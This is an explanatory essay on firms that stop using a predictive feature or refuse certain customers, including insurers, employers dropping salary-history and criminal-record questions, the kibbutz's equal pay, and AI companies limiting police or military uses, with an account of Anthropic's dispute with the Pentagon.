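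If the lender raises its interest rate to cover the losses, it overcharges its safe borrowers, and a competitor that has not adopted the test can take them. It could also avoid the extra bad loans by rejecting a larger number of creditworthy people from the other group, but competitors would lend to them. A model that predicts repayment better would reduce both problems, so the test costs least for lenders that already have good models.

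*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result with a different measure, the share of each group that buys from each firm or from none. If every firm serves the same share of each group, the groups are also equally likely to go without. But small differences can add up across firms. If each of ten lenders serves a share of one group that is three percentage points higher than its share of another, the gap between the two groups' shares without a loan can reach 30 points. A single lender that serves both groups equally removes only its own contribution to that gap.

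Thibodeau and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect profit-seeking firms to consider fairness voluntarily. They propose taxing every firm's profits at a rate that rises with how unevenly it serves different groups. In their simulations of health insurance and consumer credit, this tax made access up to 16% fairer, by their measure, than in an unregulated market. The tax would also reduce the advantage of a competitor that ignored fairness, because that competitor would pay a higher rate.

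## Employers that do not ask about past pay, criminal records or drug use

Wages play the same role in hiring as premiums do in insurance. An employer that ignores a difference in productivity between two workers offers them the same wage, so it underpays the more productive one, and a rival can outbid it for her. Suppose half the applicants for a job would produce 60,000 a year and half 40,000. An employer that treats them alike can pay each of them up to 50,000 without losing money. A rival that can tell them apart can offer the more productive half 55,000 and still make 5,000 on each.

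Yet an employer can drop a question more safely than an insurer can. Insurers usually sell to anyone who will pay the price, whereas employers choose a few people out of many and can interview them for longer to make up for the missing answer. Rivals can also bid only for good qualities they can see, and many of these don't show until someone has started work. And the best applicant for an employer is the one who will produce the most beyond her wage, who isn't always the ablest. A brilliant engineer who already earns a very high salary may be a poor bargain. Equal pay for unequal work, which the kibbutz tried, is much closer to a pooled premium than dropping a question is.

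### Dropping the question about past pay

*Amazon Joins Growing List of Employers That Won't Ask About Your Salary* (Zarya, 2018) reported that Amazon barred its hiring managers in January 2018 from asking applicants what they had earned, although its home state of Washington had no law against the question. A new California law had just made Google, Facebook and Cisco stop asking there, and most such companies applied the ban to all their American jobs.

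Many employers wanted a single rule for the whole country more than they wanted to restrain themselves. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, cited by the Los Angeles Times (2017), 46% of companies said they would follow the strictest local law that applied to them. Bank of America changed its policy for another reason, in response to a shareholder proposal about its gender gap, according to Fisher Phillips' *Bank of America is the Latest Company to Ban this Dreaded Job-interview Question* (2018).

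Employers found it fairly easy to stop asking applicants about past pay. WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, surveyed its members in February 2018 for *Banning the Use of Salary History in Job Offers Proves Less Difficult than Anticipated* (2018). Of the employers that responded, 37% had dropped the question throughout the United States, whatever local law required, and another 35% had dropped it only where the law required them to. Among those that had dropped it, 44% found this very or extremely simple and only 9% found it very or extremely difficult.

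These employers used past pay mainly to gauge what an applicant would accept. About 80% relied on it to decide what to offer, but few used it much to judge whether someone was qualified. They could also gauge what an applicant would accept in other ways. Amazon's recruiters could still discuss expected pay and competing offers, according to HR Daily Advisor. CareHere, a health care company in Nashville, began telling candidates its pay range at the start. Its head of personnel said in WHYY's *More employers avoid legal minefield by not asking about pay history* that this had brought in a bigger and more diverse pool of candidates, partly because the company no longer turned people away for having earned too much. A Philadelphia lawyer in the same article had clients who valued the question enough to keep asking until the law stopped them.

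### Why silence looks bad

Applicants can still disclose their pay when an employer stops asking about it. Those with high salaries have the most reason to do so, just as safe drivers have the most reason to volunteer for monitoring.

Suppose five applicants are worth 50,000, 60,000, 70,000, 80,000 and 90,000 a year to an employer, and that each one's past pay reveals this value. If nobody discloses it, the employer offers everyone the average, 70,000. The top two can get higher offers by showing a pay slip. Once they do, the three silent applicants are worth 60,000 on average, so the employer lowers its offer to them. The applicant worth 70,000 now gains by disclosing too, which lowers the average of the remaining two to 55,000. Then the one worth 60,000 discloses. Only the lowest-paid applicant is still silent, and the employer can infer from the silence that this applicant is worth 50,000.

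This is unravelling, but it stops early if people dislike talking about their pay. If each applicant would give up 7,000 to avoid doing so, the one worth 60,000 stays silent, because she would gain only 5,000 by disclosing her pay. The employer then can't tell her from the applicant worth 50,000, so her discomfort protects the other applicant's privacy, much as loyal customers protect an insurance pool.

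Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed about 1,000 American workers in 2019 and 2021 for *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (2024). They found that 28% would disclose their pay without being asked, 52% only if the employer asked, and 19% not at all. Men were more likely than women to disclose it unasked (34% against 22%), and differences in salary, industry and occupation did not explain the gap.

The survey also asked people how their choice would depend on what other applicants did. The table shows the share who would disclose.

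| Other applicants disclosing | If own pay looks good to the employer | If own pay looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 10% |
| At least 10% | 46% | 15% |
| At least half | 65% | 26% |
| At least 90% | 86% | 64% |

Most people with unflattering salaries would disclose them if only a small minority of applicants stayed silent. In practice, too few applicants volunteer their salaries for most people to face that choice. The share of people who said they would always volunteer theirs rose by six to eight percentage points in the 18 months between the two rounds of the survey. Agan and colleagues don't claim that the laws caused this rise, and people may act differently in real job applications than they say they would in imaginary ones.

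People were about as likely to volunteer their pay whether a law or the employer's own choice had removed the question. About 26% would do so if the law banned the question, and 30% if the employer could have asked but didn't. An employer that stops asking will therefore still learn many applicants' pay, and can use it unless it also adopts a rule against doing so. Amazon's rule barred managers from using past pay to decide whom to hire or what to offer, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Amazon bans salary history questions during interviews*. But a well-paid applicant could still tell Amazon what salary she expected, so the company was unlikely to lose her by offering too little.

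### How recruiters read silence

In a later experiment, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, paid 256 professional recruiters to assess 2,048 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters did not know that the job and the applicants were fictitious. Agan and colleagues randomly varied whether the form asked about current salary, whether the applicant gave it, and how high the salary was.

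Recruiters treated applicants who did not disclose their salary roughly as if three-quarters of comparable engineers at their current firm earned more than they did. On average, applicants who disclosed their salary received offers about $7,300 higher. The benefit was about $10,800 for men but only $3,900 for women, perhaps because recruiters expected women to be less willing to discuss their pay and so inferred less from their silence.

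In the simple model, recruiters would have assumed that silent applicants were the worst paid of all. They may have been more lenient because a high salary can also put an employer off. For each extra dollar of current pay, recruiters raised the maximum they thought the firm should pay by 65 cents and their estimate of the applicant's competing offers by 77 cents. A higher salary made an applicant look more valuable, but it raised the expected cost of hiring them slightly more. Among applicants who disclosed salaries above $70,000, each extra $10,000 reduced the chance of a callback by about four percentage points. Across all salaries, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

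So an employer that scares off some highly paid applicants may not lose much, since it might have rejected many of them anyway, whereas an insurer that loses its safest drivers loses customers it wanted to keep.

Laws that bar employers from asking about past pay seem to have had some effect, even though applicants can volunteer the answer. *US Salary History Bans* (Sinha, 2022) found that these laws narrowed the gender gap in hourly wages by two percentage points and weakened the link between workers' past and present pay. Other studies have had different results, and at least one found that the gap widened.

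### Criminal records and group averages

"Ban the box" policies remove the question about criminal records from job applications, but usually let employers check later. They aim to give people with records a chance to make their case before an employer rejects them. By 2016, 24 states, the federal government and a number of private companies had adopted such a policy, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?*.

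An employer that can no longer see whether applicants have criminal records may guess from their race instead. Suppose an employer values an applicant without a record at 100 and one with a record at 40, and calls back anyone it values above 90. It believes that 10% of the young white men who apply have records, and 30% of the young Black men. If the application form asks about records, the employer calls back everyone without one, whatever their race. If the form doesn't ask, the employer values every white applicant at 94 and every Black applicant at 82, so it calls back all the white applicants, including those with records, and none of the Black applicants. Real employers have other information and don't all use the same cut-off, so the effect should be less extreme.

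For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a criminal record and whether his name suggested that he was Black or white. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At those employers, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed, and 43% more afterward. Agan and Starr thought that employers were probably overestimating the difference in conviction rates between Black and white men.

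Doleac and Hansen (2020) found a similar pattern in employment, not just callbacks. In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, they compared places that adopted ban-the-box policies at different times and estimated that the policies reduced the employment rate of young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

That estimate is less certain than the callback result. Burton and Wasser's *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrected errors in how the original paper had recorded the laws. The effect remained in the government survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but a much larger one showed no clear effect. According to the Washington Examiner, Shoag and Veuger concluded that the policies helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions.

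The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these policies, argued that the studies had exposed racial discrimination by employers and that this was no reason to bring back the criminal-record box. That is a fair point about blame, but a Black applicant with a clean record still can't show it on the form. The same discrimination could happen at a single company that voluntarily drops the question, unless it also prevents its managers from guessing who has a record.

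### Covering the employer's risk

Agan and Starr suggested pairing ban-the-box policies with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with incentives such as larger tax credits for hiring people with records. Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2023) tested several incentives in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*. They worked with a nationwide US staffing platform to ask hiring managers at nearly a thousand businesses whether they would accept workers with records under various conditions. The managers had reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect which workers the platform sent them.

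At first, 39% of the businesses were willing. More than half were willing when the platform offered insurance against crime and safety problems, a single review of the worker's past performance, or a background check that showed a clean record for just the past year. Wage subsidies could achieve a similar increase but would cost much more.

Insurance can cost less than a subsidy when employers are too pessimistic about workers with records. Suppose an employer gains 5,000 from a good hire, loses 10,000 on a bad one, and believes that 60% of these workers would turn out well. It expects to lose 1,000 on each, so it hires none. Insurance that covers 5,000 of the loss from each bad hire would turn this into an expected gain of 1,000, as would a subsidy of 2,000 per worker. But if 90% of these workers in fact turn out well, the insurance pays out an average of only 500 per worker, while the subsidy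 still costs 2,000.

After the experiment, the platform relaxed its background check requirement and offered the insurance to interested businesses. The insurance addressed one reason employers want to see criminal records, which a ban does not do.

### Drug users and the employer that does not test

When some employers screen applicants, people who expect to fail can apply to employers that don't. In US government household surveys, people who use illegal drugs are more likely than others to say they would avoid an employer that tests for drugs. *Workplace Drug Testing and Worker Drug Use* (Carpenter, 2007) found that workers whose employers tested were less likely to have used marijuana in the past month. This difference doesn't only reflect drug users choosing employers that don't test, because some workers may have stopped using marijuana because of the tests. Employers that test also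 tend to have other drug policies, which accounted for part of the difference.

Suppose ten similar employers share 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 use drugs. Each gets 90 non-users and 10 users. Nine employers then start testing for drugs, and all the users apply to the tenth. It now has 190 applicants, and 53% of them use drugs. If only half of the users who would have applied elsewhere switch to it, the share is 38%.

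This is adverse selection, but no rival has taken the tenth employer's best applicants, because the same 90 non-users still apply. The employer can look for them by checking references or offering short trials, although screening more people costs money. If occasional drug use has no effect on the job, the employer has more good people to choose from.

Drug testing can also help groups that employers wrongly suspect. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, studied state laws that made testing easier or harder. Laws that encouraged testing increased Black employment by 7 to 30% in industries that commonly test. Without tests, employers apparently assumed that Black applicants were more likely to use drugs, and those who didn't use drugs had no way to prove it.

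The gain from a better screen also indicates what an employer gives up by not using one. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer that introduced a computerised test for job applicants at its 1,363 stores, where managers had previously screened them informally. Workers hired using the test typically stayed about 10% longer, and the stores dismissed slightly fewer of them for misconduct or poor work. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, but the retailer hired as many of them as before. Autor and Scarborough inferred that managers had already allowed for average differences between groups, so the test mainly helped them choose better people within each group.

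A retailer that refused to use such a test would miss these gains. It might also get applicants its competitor had rejected, but Autor and Scarborough followed only one company, so their results don't show whether hires at competing companies got worse.

### When one employer goes without

There is very little direct evidence that employers lose their best applicants when they alone stop using a predictive feature. Most studies examine laws, which also bind an employer's rivals, and measure effects on workers rather than employers' profits.

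The closest thing to a direct test took place in 2014, when an online marketplace for freelance work hid applicants' past hourly wages from 2,974 randomly chosen employers while 2,948 others could still see them. *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?* (Barach and Horton, 2020) compares the two groups.

Employers that could not see past wages looked at 7% more applications and questioned 13% more applicants. They filled 43% of their jobs, compared with 40% for employers that could see past wages, and hired people whose past wages were 13% lower. They rated the finished work no worse, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. When they bargained over pay, the workers got 96% of the wage they had first asked for, compared with 88% in the other group. Past wages had evidently been more useful to employers for driving down pay than for finding good workers.

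The experiment leaves out an important part of the mechanism, because applicants did not know that some employers couldn't see their past wages. Highly paid freelancers had no reason to avoid those employers, and poorly paid ones had no reason to seek them out. Applicants on the platform also name their own price, so an employer that knows less is unlikely to offer a good worker too little by mistake, as a company that sets one wage for everybody could.

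Once the platform showed past wages again, employers also went back to asking fewer questions, so they apparently didn't think the cheaper hires were worth the extra interviewing. An employer may therefore abandon this kind of constraint because it is a nuisance, even if no rival is taking its applicants.

Looser screening can still be profitable when labour is scarce. In the earlier example, the business expected to lose 1,000 on each worker with a criminal record. If the job would otherwise stay empty because of a staff shortage, a good hire might be worth 10,000 instead of 5,000, and the business can expect to gain 2,000 per worker even without insurance.

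Not asking can also benefit an employer when rivals wrongly reject good workers. If 90% of people with criminal records would do the job well but most companies turn them all away, an employer that considers them faces less competition to hire them and may not need to pay as much. Its advantage shrinks if other employers notice how well these workers do and start hiring them too.

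## Equal pay in the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli community that paid its members equally, whatever their skill, for most of the twentieth century. An engineer and a kitchen worker had the same budget, apart from adjustments for need. No law required this, and employers in the cities paid by skill, so the most productive members had the most to gain by leaving. They were free to go, but nearly every kibbutz kept equal pay into the 1990s.

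Young immigrants from eastern Europe, most of them socialists, founded the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members in total, and most had between 200 and 600 members each. They had begun as farms and later added factories.

*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) treats equal pay as a kind of insurance. The founders did not know which of them would turn out to be able, healthy or lucky. Malaria was common and on some days could keep half of a community's workers in bed. Sharing everything was a sensible bargain at that stage, but it became a worse one for those who later found they could earn more than average.

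Suppose half the members could earn 60,000 a year and the other half 40,000, inside or outside the kibbutz. Equal shares come to 50,000, so the more productive members each give up 10,000, which corresponds to the overcharge, g. Now suppose the community also owns assets that give each member another 12,000 a year, and that people who leave get none of this income. Each member then gets 62,000, so the more productive members do better by staying.

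If the assets provide only 6,000, the equal share is 56,000 and the productive members leave. To keep them, the community has to pay them 60,000, which leaves 52,000 for everyone else. That is still far more equal than the city. In Abramitzky's model, which also has equal numbers of each type, full equality survives without departures if

K ≥ (θH − θL) / 2

Here K is the shared wealth per member, and θH and θL are what the more and less productive members can earn. The right-hand side is g, and K is part of the loyalty value, w. The acquisition cost, a, is close to zero because a member who wants a better-paid job can look for one herself.

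If the productive members leave instead, those who stay inherit their share of the assets and again end up with 52,000. If the community is in debt, those who stay get no such compensation, because each departure leaves fewer people to repay the debt.

### What a member lost by leaving

Anything that made leaving less attractive than staying can count towards w, whether it improved life in the kibbutz or reduced the value of the outside offer.

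Shared property was the most deliberate of these forces. The bylaws required members to hand over all their assets and income. Members did not own their homes, and anyone who left received only a modest sum. People born in a kibbutz had contributed no property, but they too would have left with almost nothing because their parents had no savings to give them. Leavers also lost the use of the swimming pools, tennis courts and cultural centres, which were better than those in most other places. Few members left after the age of 45.

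For many years the kibbutzim also discouraged members from earning a high-school diploma and did not allow them to attend college. By the 1970s members could study subjects the community needed, such as agronomy, but not law. If a member could have earned 60,000 with a general education but only 56,000 with the one she got, the restriction added 4,000 to w. It may also have made the community poorer. Kibbutzim later began to pay by productivity, and students in those that changed earlier invested more in their schooling.

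Screening kept out people who would have lowered the equal share. Applicants lived in the kibbutz for a year or two before members voted on them, and from the mid-1980s a central organisation also vetted them. If open entry would have cut the share from 56,000 to 53,000, screening gave each member 3,000 more to lose by leaving.

Monitoring protected the share in a similar way. Members worked, ate and brought up children among the same few hundred people, so everyone soon heard about a shirker. One veteran of Degania remembered a man who left the morning after a frosty evening in the dining hall, although nobody had said a word to him. In every census from 1961 to 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews. The quality of their work is harder to judge, but in a 2005 survey, members of the more equal communities rated the work ethic around them lower than members of the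 less equal ones did. Constant scrutiny also makes life worse for anyone who values privacy, and that loss has to be subtracted from w.

Belief in equality directly increased w, since a committed socialist would accept a lower income to live by it. Kibbutz schools taught this belief, but each generation was less committed than the one before, perhaps because the founders had chosen this life and their grandchildren were born into it. In *The Limits of the Commune*, Nye (2020) attributes the kibbutz's early success to ideology, the special circumstances of Israel's founding, and well-designed rules on entry and behaviour.

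### Who left and who joined

In *The effect of redistribution on migration*, Abramitzky (2009) followed individuals from the 1983 census to the 1995 census to find out who left. All kibbutzim still paid equally during this period. Of the 1,577 members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 (22%) had left by 1995.

Members who had finished high school were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than those who had not. Members in highly skilled occupations were over eight points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled occupations were over nine points less likely. Kibbutz leavers were also more skilled than people who left other rural areas, so the tendency of educated people to move from the countryside to cities doesn't fully explain the pattern.

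Members who left the kibbutz for the city earned more there than natives with similar observable characteristics. According to *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, even the less educated leavers tended to have abilities that showed in their later wages but not in their schooling. Equal pay had therefore cost some members more income than their qualifications would suggest.

Only 90 of the 16,789 people who lived outside the kibbutzim in 1983 had joined one by 1995. Those who joined had been earning about 20% less than those who did not. Low earners were no more likely than others to move to other rural areas, so it was probably equal pay, not country life, that attracted those who joined. Kibbutzim seem to have screened applicants better on traits they could check, such as education. Entrants were no less educated than other people, but they had earned less than others with similar education.

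This is adverse selection in both entry and exit, although it was slow. Nearly four-fifths of the members in the sample stayed for all 12 years, even though the period included a financial crisis.

### A debt crisis that hit some communities harder

In the decade before the crisis, the kibbutzim borrowed heavily to build factories and to enlarge members' homes for children who were moving in with their parents from separate houses. High inflation kept reducing the real value of the debts. In 1985 the government introduced a programme to stop inflation, with loans linked to prices and very high interest rates, and many kibbutzim suddenly owed more than they could repay.

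The kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts and kept their living standards similar. After negotiations with the government and the banks, new regulations ended the guarantee, so each community had to rely on its own wealth. A 1994 assessment put 31 kibbutzim in the strongest group and 27 in the weakest, which could not repay their debts without help. A high-tech boom in the 1990s then raised what skilled members could earn elsewhere, so for many communities g was rising just after w had fallen.

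The boom affected all the kibbutzim, but the debts affected some much more than others. Abramitzky used this difference to test whether richer communities stayed more equal. He collected data on 184 kibbutzim and combined several measures of wealth, such as credit ratings and fixed capital, into one score for each. He measured ideology by the share of votes for socialist parties, the fall in that share over 20 years, and whether the community belonged to Artzi, the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements. The table shows how each factor changed the estimated chance that a kibbutz kept full equality, allowing for wealth and other differences.

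| Change | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth score higher by one standard deviation | 13.6% | 25.8% |
| Ideology score higher by one standard deviation | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Belonging to Artzi | 13.5% | 23% |
| Socialist vote fell by a further 10 percentage points | 12.1% | 4.1% |

Richer communities also lost fewer members while pay was still equal. The exit rate averaged about 6%, and was 0.57 percentage points lower for each step up a four-grade credit rating. The socialist vote did not predict how many people left.

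The number of members in a kibbutz made no clear difference to equality, perhaps because all the communities were small enough for members to monitor one another through gossip. Communities with older members tended to move further from equal pay. Although retired members gained from sharing, they also depended on the earnings of younger members and would have suffered most if those members left.

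Wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in equality, ideology alone 6%, and the two together 17%. In the 2007 draft, Abramitzky concluded that ideology mattered less than economic forces. The abstract of the published version, Abramitzky (2008), omits that ranking and states only that ideology helped sustain equality.

On average, 90% of the votes in these communities went to socialist parties. Because almost all of the communities shared a belief in socialism, that belief could explain little of the difference between them, even if none would have lasted without it. Wealth improved a community's chances of keeping equal pay but was far from a guarantee, since most of the variation remained unexplained.

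### The communities that still pay equally

In the early 2000s, 39 kibbutzim had full equality and about 40 were undecided. Another 64 had introduced some differences in pay. The largest group, 110 communities, based members' budgets mostly on their own earnings but still provided a safety net. These communities paid for it by taking a much larger share of each extra shekel a member earned than Israel's income tax did. Only three had given up sharing altogether. By the beginning of 2010, 192 kibbutzim had adopted differential pay, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*.

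*Communal and Interwoven Kibbutzim* (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026), a Hebrew-language survey, gives the latest count. At the end of 2025, 26 kibbutzim were fully communal. Another seven were mixed, with equal sharing for existing members who wanted it and differential pay for new members. Together, these 33 made up 12.5% of all kibbutzim. Five years earlier, there were 39 communal kibbutzim. Four of the 33 have decided to switch to differential pay, and eight are discussing a change.

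Getz and Goldemberg expect the mixed kind of kibbutz to be a long transition, because nobody new can join the equal sharing. Members who were promised equal sharing and organised their lives around it still have it, while new members, who may have better offers elsewhere, never have to share equally.

Ideology seems to have delayed the change more than prevented it. Artzi's communities were once clearly more likely to keep equal pay, but by the end of 2025 only 11% were communal or mixed, compared with 12% in the other main movement. The number of communal religious kibbutzim fell from six to three in about six years. Size still does not seem to matter much. The remaining communities average 312 members, close to the 1995 average of 317 in Abramitzky's main sample, and range from 93 to 1,100.

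### Members who are also owners

An ordinary firm that paid everyone equally would find it much harder to keep its best workers than a kibbutz did. An employee who resigns keeps her house and savings, whereas a kibbutz member who left gave up her claim to almost everything her family had built. Professional partnerships are more like the kibbutz, since a lawyer who leaves may have to give up clients and the benefit of the firm's reputation.

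Members could also vote on how the kibbutz paid them. A driver who dislikes a pooled premium can only leave, but a high-earning kibbutz member could stay and argue for reform. Those who gained from equal pay might even support her, because they would lose all of her income if she left. Blue Cross made a similar calculation when it gave up community rating, starting with large employers.

The evidence on wealth also has weaknesses. Abramitzky thinks that a community's losses depended largely on luck and the timing of its loans, but also on its financial managers. A well-run kibbutz might therefore have been both richer and more content with equal pay. His measures of wealth date from 1994 to 2002, by which time many skilled members had left. Their departures may have made some communities poorer, even if poverty also led people to leave. He points out that reform should have improved a community's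 credit rating, which would make the link between wealth and equality look weaker than it was. This addresses the concern that reforms affected the wealth measures, but not the concern about earlier departures.

A few kibbutzim moved away from equal pay in the mid-1990s, and fewer people left them afterwards. In 2013 the kibbutz population grew by 3%, faster than Israel's, according to the Jerusalem Institute. Under the reforms, people who wanted their pay to reflect their work no longer had to move to the city. The remaining communal kibbutzim were increasingly those whose members still wanted equality or could best afford it.

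Wealth helped communal kibbutzim keep equal pay, which makes it hard to judge equal pay by how their residents feel today. The *Survey of Public Opinion in the Kibbutzim in 2026* (Palgi and Orchan, 2026) covered 1,963 residents in February of that year. Those in communal kibbutzim rated their community better in most respects than those in reformed ones, and more of them expected it to support them in illness, old age or financial trouble. But they were also more likely to report tension and conflict between members. Residents of richer kibbutzim gave better ratings too, so some of the communal kibbutzim's advantage may come from their wealth.

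## AI companies that refused police or military work

When an AI company refuses police or military work, the buyer it turned away will look for another supplier, so a rival doesn't need a way to predict who that buyer is.

### Facial recognition for American police

Over four days in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on facial recognition. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed the technology.

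These promises were limited. Amazon's service terms apply the moratorium to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, but allow them to use the service to look for missing people. Amazon also exempted organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which help investigators find trafficking victims. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office listed both organisations among the four outside facial recognition services that federal law enforcement agencies had used. Microsoft's promise covered only the United States, where it said it was already not selling the technology to police.

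The companies also had little police business to lose. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. Most departments that used facial recognition bought it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, and could keep using it. The chief executive of Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photos it has copied from the internet, promoted the company by pointing out that it was staying in the market while Amazon and IBM were leaving. In 2023 he told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

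Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft added its ban to the terms of its face recognition service in 2022 and to the terms of the service that sells OpenAI's models in 2024. IBM, however, won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise, which had covered only general-purpose software and certain uses.

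The two clearest promises have lasted, but they cost little and probably did not stop many searches. That same month, Boston's city council instead banned city agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. Banning the buyer from using the technology leaves much less business for another supplier to take.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had a contract for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to automatically identify objects in drone footage. Google told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked internal emails included a forecast of up to $250 million a year. Over 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance that violated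 international norms.

Other companies continued the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, became its main software supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft won subcontracts. In 2024 Palantir received a contract of up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which by then combined many sources of intelligence and helped commanders choose targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google might not have won that work, which went well beyond labelling drone footage, but it had given up an early place in the programme.

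The pledge still left Google free to sell the military other things. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won a military cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its senior executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each.

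Google's stated reason for dropping the pledge concerned rival countries more than rival companies, and there is no evidence that it did so because it was losing particular contracts. But its reason for making the pledge had also weakened. In 2018, a contract that brought in very little money put Google at risk of losing engineers it could not easily replace. By 2025, the military AI market was much larger, and Google's main competitors were already in it.

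### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, willingly supplied the military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov from March 2025. Its terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

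In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable.

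Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. To its knowledge, they had not held up the military's use of its models so far. A Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

If both sides were right about this, the restriction made very little practical difference to the Pentagon. Replacing Claude meant removing it from classified systems and from several contractors' products. By the condition g ≤ a + w from the insurance example, Anthropic should have kept this customer. But the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set limits at all. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered every contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term. The order applied to every supplier, as a common rule would,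 but it required them to give up such limits rather than adopt them.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military systems, or might use an emergency production law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

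### From a lost contract to a blacklist

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually leaves, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do so, but the government went much further. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued that day, Anthropic said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the status of the negotiations.

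The formal designation that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation restricted customers only when they used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it had found a replacement.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Lin (2026), temporarily blocked the government's measures but noted that the Pentagon was free to switch from Claude to other providers. In her final judgment in August, she found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that one official had written that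 the two sides were "very close". The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the law covered this risk whatever the company's motives. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same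 label.

If the ruling stands, other suppliers that refuse the Pentagon's terms will risk losing business from its contractors as well as from the Pentagon itself, whereas refusing a private company's terms risks only that company's business.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's systems, but the California judgment struck down the ban across the rest of the government and the order against contractors' other dealings with the company. The administration is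 divided over Anthropic, according to Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

### Who replaced Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The contract language it published allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it too had red lines against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits partly by running the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff.

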